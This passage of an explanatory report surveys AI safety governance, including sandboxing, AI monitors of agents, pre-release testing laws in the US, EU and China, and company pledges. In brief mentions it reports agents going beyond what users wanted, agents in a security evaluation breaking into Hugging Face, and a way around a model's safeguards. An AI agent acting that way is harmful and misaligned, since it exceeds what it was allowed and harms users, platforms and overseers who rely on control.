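Asking less often is more effective. Anthropic found that sandboxing, which confines the agent to certain files and websites, reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. In the example, that would leave 32 requests, which would take just over five minutes to read. The sandbox also limits the damage from any request she approves by mistake.

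Another approach is to have a second AI model review the agent's actions and block the risky ones. Anthropic's version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It is clearly better than no checks, but not necessarily better than a careful person. Users are more likely to pay attention to an agent's prompts, as people did to the British overdraft alerts, if the agent prompts them only about actions they can't undo.

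## Safety testing before release

A safety feature can protect people only from problems that somebody has found. The best time to look for them is before release, while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back.

At this stage, the developer may skip a test or a document, and the government may never respond. Suppose a company plans to release a model on June 30, and in early June its engineers are only halfway through testing whether the model can break into computer networks. If testing is by invitation, the company can release the model on time without telling anyone. If it has a duty to publish, it can release the model once it has published certain documents. If it has a duty to give access, it must hand the model to officials and wait a fixed number of days, but can then release it whatever they found. If it needs approval, it cannot release the model until officials agree.

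### Testing by invitation

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, but only when developers agree. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024 and since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

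Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have weaker safeguards or none. A tester who used the ordinary version might see the model refuse to write an attack and never learn that it was capable of writing one.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST doesn't report how many models the same companies released without an evaluation, or what the companies changed because of the evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, adds that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

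President Trump added another invitation with Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model".
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
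3. Help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, for example to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. Because the test is classified, a developer can't look up the threshold and has to ask. The test leaves out other dangers, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a biological weapon would not be covered.

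The 30-day period is a maximum and ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. If the company in the example wanted banks to have its model on June 15, it could give the government access from May 16. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

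The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. On paper, a developer may therefore release its model even if it ignores the invitation or its 30 days end before the testers finish.

### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but chose not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about a briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, says the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

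Models with published weights seem to be left out, which is odd because a developer can't recall them if testers find a problem late. Nolan adds that some companies working with open weights worry that customers will prefer closed models the government appears to have approved.

Companies reportedly have to submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to launch. This makes the test more accurate but leaves less time to act on the results. A company that submits a nearly finished model 30 days before launch, and learns 28 days later that the model can break into hospital networks, has two days to fix the problem or must delay the launch.

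In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked President Trump in September to release the framework. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a policy group that favours enforceable federal rules. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns against regulation. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted the standards, requirements and structure to be public. Without these, a small developer can't tell what the government expects of it, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike.

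### How voluntary the framework is

On June 12, ten days after the order, the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

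The order's disclaimer rules out only a licensing requirement based on that one section. The government keeps its powers under other laws, such as export controls. So a developer may still release a model without asking permission, but officials can sometimes stop it afterwards.

This kind of government intervention limits a developer's freedom, but it differs from a licence in who has to act. Under a licence, a model stays unreleased if officials do nothing. Here officials had to step in against Anthropic and make a request to OpenAI. The Center for American Progress has shown that the government can hold back a release, and that OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But two companies in one summer don't show that every developer now needs permission. The Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint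 is about procedure, since a developer facing a secret standard doesn't know what it must do to satisfy officials and may find it hard to challenge them in court.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

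The Accord had no dates until the companies met the president's AI task force on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, report these deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".
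- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

The company must hire the auditor by a set date, but the auditor has no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A developer could hire an auditor on December 30, release a new model on January 2 before the audit began, and still meet the deadline. According to Stan, the task force could do little about this because it has no statutory authority.

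The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is even looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Each company can decide when testing is appropriate, so a developer that never tests a model can argue that it has kept the promise.

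Even a company that kept all of these voluntary promises could release a model before anyone outside the company had finished testing it.

### A duty to publish in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish safety documents. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

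Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises those assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. The company doesn't send the model to the state or wait for an answer before release.

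SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but does not set the tests. In the example, if the company has promised to finish its hacking test before release, launching on June 30 with the test half done would break the law. If it has promised only to "consider relevant evaluations", the launch is probably lawful. Making voluntary promises enforceable also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

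A company can change its framework too, and must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. So it could in principle drop the promise on June 29, release the model the next day, and tell the public in late July. It would still have to describe its assessments honestly in the release report, which limits how much it could hide.

Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the revenue from a popular model, though a large developer may care more about being caught lying publicly than about the fine.

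New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, as Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2026) reported in *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million.

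Illinois has passed S.B. 315, which the consultancy ML Strategies describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. An annual audit checks the company more than any particular model. If a developer passes its audit in January and releases a far more capable model in February, the next audit may be 11 months away.

Congress may replace these state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would require much the same documents as the states do, including a report "before, or concurrently with" release.

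The draft would also require developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, as California already does. A first check at release can come too late to prevent harm. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to agents in a security evaluation of an unreleased model.

### The European duty to assess and reduce risk

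Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the serious risks it finds. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

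The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval and can sell the model even if the Commission never replies to its notice. But the Commission can demand information, test the model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation in California.

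The Act describes the duties in general terms, so developers have to work out what counts as a sufficient evaluation. The voluntary code of practice gives one answer. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, to bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and to send the Commission a report on the model, normally by release.

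Companies may decline to sign the code, but they must still meet the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and still has to show compliance by some other means. A company that signs knows roughly what officials will look for, while one that doesn't has to persuade them that its own method is good enough. This resembles a penalty default, since a company that doesn't sign can expect more questions.

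In the example, a signatory with a half-finished hacking test could hardly claim to have judged the risk, so it should delay the launch. But the company makes that judgement first, and the Commission may not see the report until launch day. Officials would then have to act quickly to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

The EU has postponed a separate set of duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. Before selling such a system, a company will have to check that it meets standards for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Most companies will do this check themselves, but some products will need one from an outside body. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Until December 2, 2027, a company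 that sells a hiring program without testing it breaks none of these rules, although the law against discrimination still applies.

### Access for the NSA and a 21-day wait

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. The bill would require a company to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release.

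The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would cover the biological weapon risk that the executive order's threshold leaves out. It would also cover a dangerous model that took too little computing power to train to meet a fixed threshold like California's. A new board would develop the tests for deciding which abilities count, but developers would face uncertainty because they would have to judge whether a model was covered before anyone in government had seen it.

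The bill would require the company to provide access to its model, but it sets no deadline for the NSA to test the model, and the company could ignore the guidance the NSA shares. This is weaker than the "mandatory secure testing environment" described in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), says the bill would create a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing system. It notes that the bill has no rule for tests that are unfinished after 21 days or for disagreements about the results.

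In the example, the company would have to hand over its model by June 9. If the NSA found on June 29 that the model could shut down a power grid, it could tell the company, but S.5061 would not let it stop the launch the next day. The government would have to use another power, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic.

A company that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that in about five minutes, so the minimum alone would not deter it, though a court could impose a larger fine. A company that gave access late would apparently keep paying until the NSA issued its guidance, while one that gave access on time would owe nothing even if the guidance never came.

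Before suing, the attorney general would have to notify the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. A company can easily withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, so it could release early, wait for the notice, and withdraw in time to avoid the fine. But if it had published the model's weights, it could no longer withdraw the model, and the remedy would fail.

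Access also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive information about models in federal systems, even under the voluntary order, could attract attackers. S.5061 would increase that risk by requiring the model weights themselves.

Warner later sought to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would create an AI Safety Board and set a period of 45 days instead of 21. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

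Unanimous consent is itself an opt-out procedure, because the bill passes unless a senator objects. One objection shows only that one senator opposed the bill or wanted a debate. S.5061 has not become law either, and King & Spalding thought Warner's July package was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Filing before launch in China

China comes closest to requiring approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Most general chatbots fall into this category.

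Before a company launches a public chatbot, the regulator has in practice required a filing that involves more than sending in a form. Local officials review the documents and may test the model before passing the case to the national office, and the company can't treat the lack of a reply as permission. On paper, the older rules on recommendation algorithms, which the 2023 measures refer to, require roughly just the form. A company files within ten working days *after* starting its service, and officials have 30 working days to register it or explain why not.

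The technical standard that companies use sets unusually specific tests. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The second limit discourages a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse nearly everything.

Most of this concerns what the chatbot tells people, including whether it follows the government's political line, and much less of it concerns whether the model could help someone attack a computer network. So a Chinese company can wait months for permission to launch a chatbot without anyone having measured its most dangerous abilities. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, such as those it uses only for its own research.

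By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the filing. The system therefore lets many services through, but the total doesn't show how many companies gave up, waited a long time or changed their models to pass.

### The regimes compared

The table shows what happens when a developer wants to release a model but has skipped the required or expected step, tests are unfinished, or the government hasn't responded.

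| Regime and status in December 2026 | If the developer skips the step | If tests are unfinished | If the government doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements (voluntary) | It may release | No published rule prevents release | It may release |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | It may release, unless officials use another power | No published rule; access lasts 30 days at most | No published rule prevents release |
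| White House Accord (voluntary) | It breaks a promise but no law | It may release; the auditor has no finishing date | It may release |
| Paris Call (voluntary) | It breaks a promise but no law | It may release; testing is only "where appropriate" | It may release |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | It risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation | Depends on the developer's own framework | It may release |
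| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | It risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Depends on the developer's own framework | It may release |
| EU AI Act, largest models (in force) | It risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover and an order to withdraw | It risks breaking the Act; signatories of the code should wait | It may release |
| S.5061 (a bill) | It would risk a fine of at least $100,000 a day | It could release after 21 days | It could release after 21 days |
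| China's filing rules (in force) | It may not offer the service to the public | It has to wait | It has to wait |

Of the regimes in the table, only China's keeps a model from the public if officials do nothing. Under the others, officials have to act to stop a release, and several of those regimes give them no power to do so.

### What happens when testers are too slow

Officials may stay silent because they are satisfied or because they have too few staff. For example, if a hypothetical agency can properly test two models a month and developers submit five, three go without proper testing each month.

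If developers may release a model after a 21-day wait without approval, three models a month reach the public before their tests are finished. If release requires approval, those three join a queue each month instead. After a year, 36 models are waiting, and a developer that submits one then can expect to wait about 18 months. The same shortage of testers exposes the public to the risk of untested models under the first rule and keeps models from people who would have benefited under the second.

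The two rules also differ in how much pressure they create to fix the shortage of testers. Developers stuck in a queue will complain and may offer to pay for more testers. When models are released untested, few people notice until one does harm. An agency with a deadline and no power to extend it could therefore stay understaffed for years.

American merger law uses a compromise in which companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead, so they have to pick out the few mergers that need more attention. They can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block a merger they normally have to go to court.

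A testing law could work similarly. If the agency did nothing within 21 days, the developer could release the model, but officials who saw a worrying result could extend the wait to finish the test. The law would have to limit the number of extensions, because an agency that could renew them forever would in effect have the power to approve or block releases. The law would also have to specify how much evidence justifies an extension.

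*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Officials who found on day 20 that a model could shut down a power grid could then block it, whereas S.5061 would only let them give advice. But they would still have to find the problem and act in time. If the draft replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without its own publication duty, and the agency never looked at a model, the public would have less information about it than California's law provides now.

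## What companies do when testing and disclosure are voluntary

Experiments on defaults are a poor guide to whether a developer will test a model when no law requires it, because their subjects were individuals rather than companies. A frontier developer has lawyers who read the rules, a budget for testing, and rivals about to release similar models.

A company may keep testing by default even when no rule requires it. Once it has hired a testing team and put tests in its release schedule, testing continues unless somebody decides to stop it. Stopping could also damage the company's reputation, especially if it is the first to do so. But companies also fear being the first to delay a release, because a rival may take their customers.

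Suppose, using invented figures, that a test would delay a release by six weeks. The delay would cost the company $300 million in lost customers if its rivals didn't wait, but only $30 million if they had to wait too, because most customers would stay. The test has a 1% chance of preventing an accident that would cost the company $5 billion, so its expected benefit is $50 million. The company would therefore skip the test if it alone had to wait, but run it if everyone did.

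### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included testing their models, sharing information about risks and protecting their models' weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores them using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

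The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All of them reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the body that later became CAISI.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average, 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, as it also reports.)

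Some of these scores may be too low, because companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Others are too high, because companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company may already have been doing what it promised.

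### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

The frameworks were due in February 2025. That month, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts 12 companies with a published framework and six with none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that had not kept the promise.

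The promise made at the summit could have prompted at most nine of the 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. Some of the companies without a framework may not have had a model near the frontier.

A company can publish a safety framework without committing to much in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

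The criteria were demanding because the team adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety rules. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the science being too young.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An outsider can't show that a company has broken a promise to consider something, so California's fine for violating a framework does little to enforce such promises.

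### How the same companies score now

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and chose how much weight to give each one. They used public evidence up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

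The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The grades therefore partly reflect whether a company agrees and cooperates with the institute. They can't show how well a company protects its model weights, because companies rarely disclose that.

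AI companies seem to have become less transparent, though the fall in their scores exaggerates the change. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models and users. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop came from making several indicators harder and adding companies that had never been scored before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, and in 2025 it didn't.

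| Company | 2023 White House promises, on evidence to the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | C |
| Google | 77% | −6 | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Amazon | 67% | −2 | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D+ |
| Mistral | Did not sign | −37 | F |
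| xAI | Did not sign | First scored in 2025, with 14 out of 100 | F |

The columns measure different things, so OpenAI's 83% in one and C in another don't mean that it became less safe. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than Meta on all three measures, which suggests that the differences between companies are real.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all ranked in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a company can protect its reputation by staying close to its rivals, and it can lower its standards as long as they lower theirs too.

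Bad publicity can still push a company to disclose a specific policy. By July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to have published its full whistleblowing policy. According to the report, it did so only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company.

### Promises to pause

The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own if they approached certain limits on how dangerous a model could be.

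Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the index, said in an interview for *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy promised a pause once the company crossed certain thresholds. Under the newest version, she said, Anthropic would only consider pausing if its competitors did the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their promises entirely.

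Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But the proposals require several companies in several countries, including the US and China, to stop at the same time on terms they can verify. The proposals don't define what would start the pause or who would decide, and every company continues until somebody arranges all this.

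Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and that only binding standards for everyone would work. Tegmark is an advocate, but the change in Anthropic's policy supports his conclusion. When only one company has to stop, it bears all the losses from waiting, as in the example of the six-week test.

### Late and missing safety reports

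Several companies have released models without first publishing a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report about six weeks later.

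Google and OpenAI each decided for themselves whether their promises applied. Their explanations may have been sincere, and GPT-4.1 was indeed not OpenAI's most capable model. But the public could use the "experimental" Gemini for three weeks without being able to read Google's test results.

California's SB 53 now gives companies less discretion over reporting, because the duty to report depends partly on how much computing power a company used to train the model. But companies still don't have to answer private surveys. In 2026, for the first time, xAI didn't return the questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return it either.

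### Whether "voluntary" testing is compulsory in practice

Like the Center for American Progress, other commentators think that American developers no longer have a real choice about government testing. They point out that the executive branch can restrict exports, award or withhold contracts, and influence which partners get a model early. A developer that refused a test would risk officials using these powers against it, so a sensible one will accept, even though the June 2026 order says it does not create a licence. Officials wouldn't need to punish anyone if developers believed that they might. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

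The best evidence of government pressure is an August 2026 letter from five Democratic senators, which Senator Mark Warner's office published with *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). It explains how the June export controls on Anthropic ended public access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company to immediately cut off access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it had to turn off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days of private negotiations.

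The senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real, but objected to the secrecy and unpredictability. They warned that customers who can't rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones. They also asked what legal authority officials had for any informal requests to change a model, including requests made under threat of export controls. The senators seem to have suspected such requests, but their question doesn't prove that officials made any.

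OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public faster, on July 9. That was 13 days after the limited release that the government had requested so officials could assess the model, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Neither case shows what happens to a company that refuses a test. OpenAI agreed to wait. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the government, and the order against it came before the voluntary framework existed. Officials said their concern was about a model already in use, and they later described the problem as a narrow way around the model's safeguards. The order does show that a company can cooperate with testers and still receive such an order.

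Other evidence suggests that the pressure has limits. xAI released Grok 4.5 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, as Hiscott and colleagues report, and the senators' letter mentions no intervention against either. Officials may have been less worried about those models, or may have dealt with the companies privately. Krishan reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models in February 2026 and lost the contract as a result.

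The claim is therefore probably right for a leading American developer whose new model is much better at hacking than any earlier model. Such a company would take a large risk by refusing a test. But nobody has shown that the claim holds for other companies or other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Informal pressure also gives the public no right to see the results.

### Companies that make themselves wait

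Anthropic has recently set itself some defaults that favour waiting. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

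Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no company willing to commit to moving first. Anthropic has now delayed training without waiting for its rivals, so competition doesn't rule out every pause. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic can change all three rules at any time.

The rules also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under the release pause, a new model stays unreleased until Anthropic decides its filters are good enough. The 14-day rule sets a waiting period instead of a standard. If Anthropic finishes a model on March 1, its researchers can start using it for this work on March 15 unless somebody decides they should wait longer. That gives the safety team two weeks to object, but the team has to notice a problem and speak up.

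Anthropic's six-week training delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the announcement doesn't stop other companies from training.

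This estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of the future, and it covers only one kind of benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities. The public will find that hard to judge, because companies disclose least about security.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors could check such claims. Each company that signed the White House Accord has promised to hire one, but the company chooses and pays the auditor itself. An auditor that reports serious problems may lose the contract next year, so it has a reason to be lenient.

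The Accord does little to prevent this, as Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*. It doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether they work. The developer could also leave the most serious risks out of the audit, and customers might still take a good result as approval of the whole system.

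Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. But anyone can check the gaps she describes by reading the Accord. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of auditors' work. These measures would help, but a developer could still choose the most lenient qualified firm.

Changing who picks and pays the auditor can make audits much more accurate. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to industrial plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met pollution limits than auditors the plants chose and paid. Plants with randomly assigned auditors also cut their pollution.

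A similar system for AI could have developers pay into a fund and an independent body assign the auditors. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, because experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. There may also be few qualified firms that don't already work for a developer. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial ties to outside evaluators, which is useful but depends on honest answers.

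### What a legal duty adds

Companies seem to respond to legal deadlines. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI's response is the strongest evidence, because its low grades suggest that it cares less than the others about its reputation for safety.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reads the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. That interpretation is fair for testing and pauses, but less fair for publication, because California already required it.

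Some of the new frameworks still lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The same companies also weakened their promises to pause as these laws came in. This may be because of competition, but it may also be because companies can be fined for breaking their frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

A legal duty can also encourage companies to do no more than it requires. The index's reviewers thought the grades of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. They criticised both for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government.

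No study has compared similar companies under voluntary and mandatory rules, so the evidence is only suggestive. Voluntary rules have worked best for actions that take little effort or help sales, such as reporting what a model can do, and for the few companies that want a reputation for safety. They have worked badly when keeping a promise meant falling behind a rival. A mandatory rule for every developer is therefore likely to achieve more for tests that delay a release, provided that the law specifies the tests instead of letting each company write its own.

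## Who must prove safety before release and fault after harm

A law that specifies the tests a developer must run also has to say who has the burden of proof, because that determines what happens when the results are inconclusive. The model stays unreleased if the developer must prove it safe, but can be released if the regulator must prove it unsafe.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should bear the burden of proving safety. Regulators would list the main risks and set the highest acceptable probability for each. The paper's examples include 1 in 100,000 for a major security crisis caused by AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. A developer would then have to show that its risks were below those limits.

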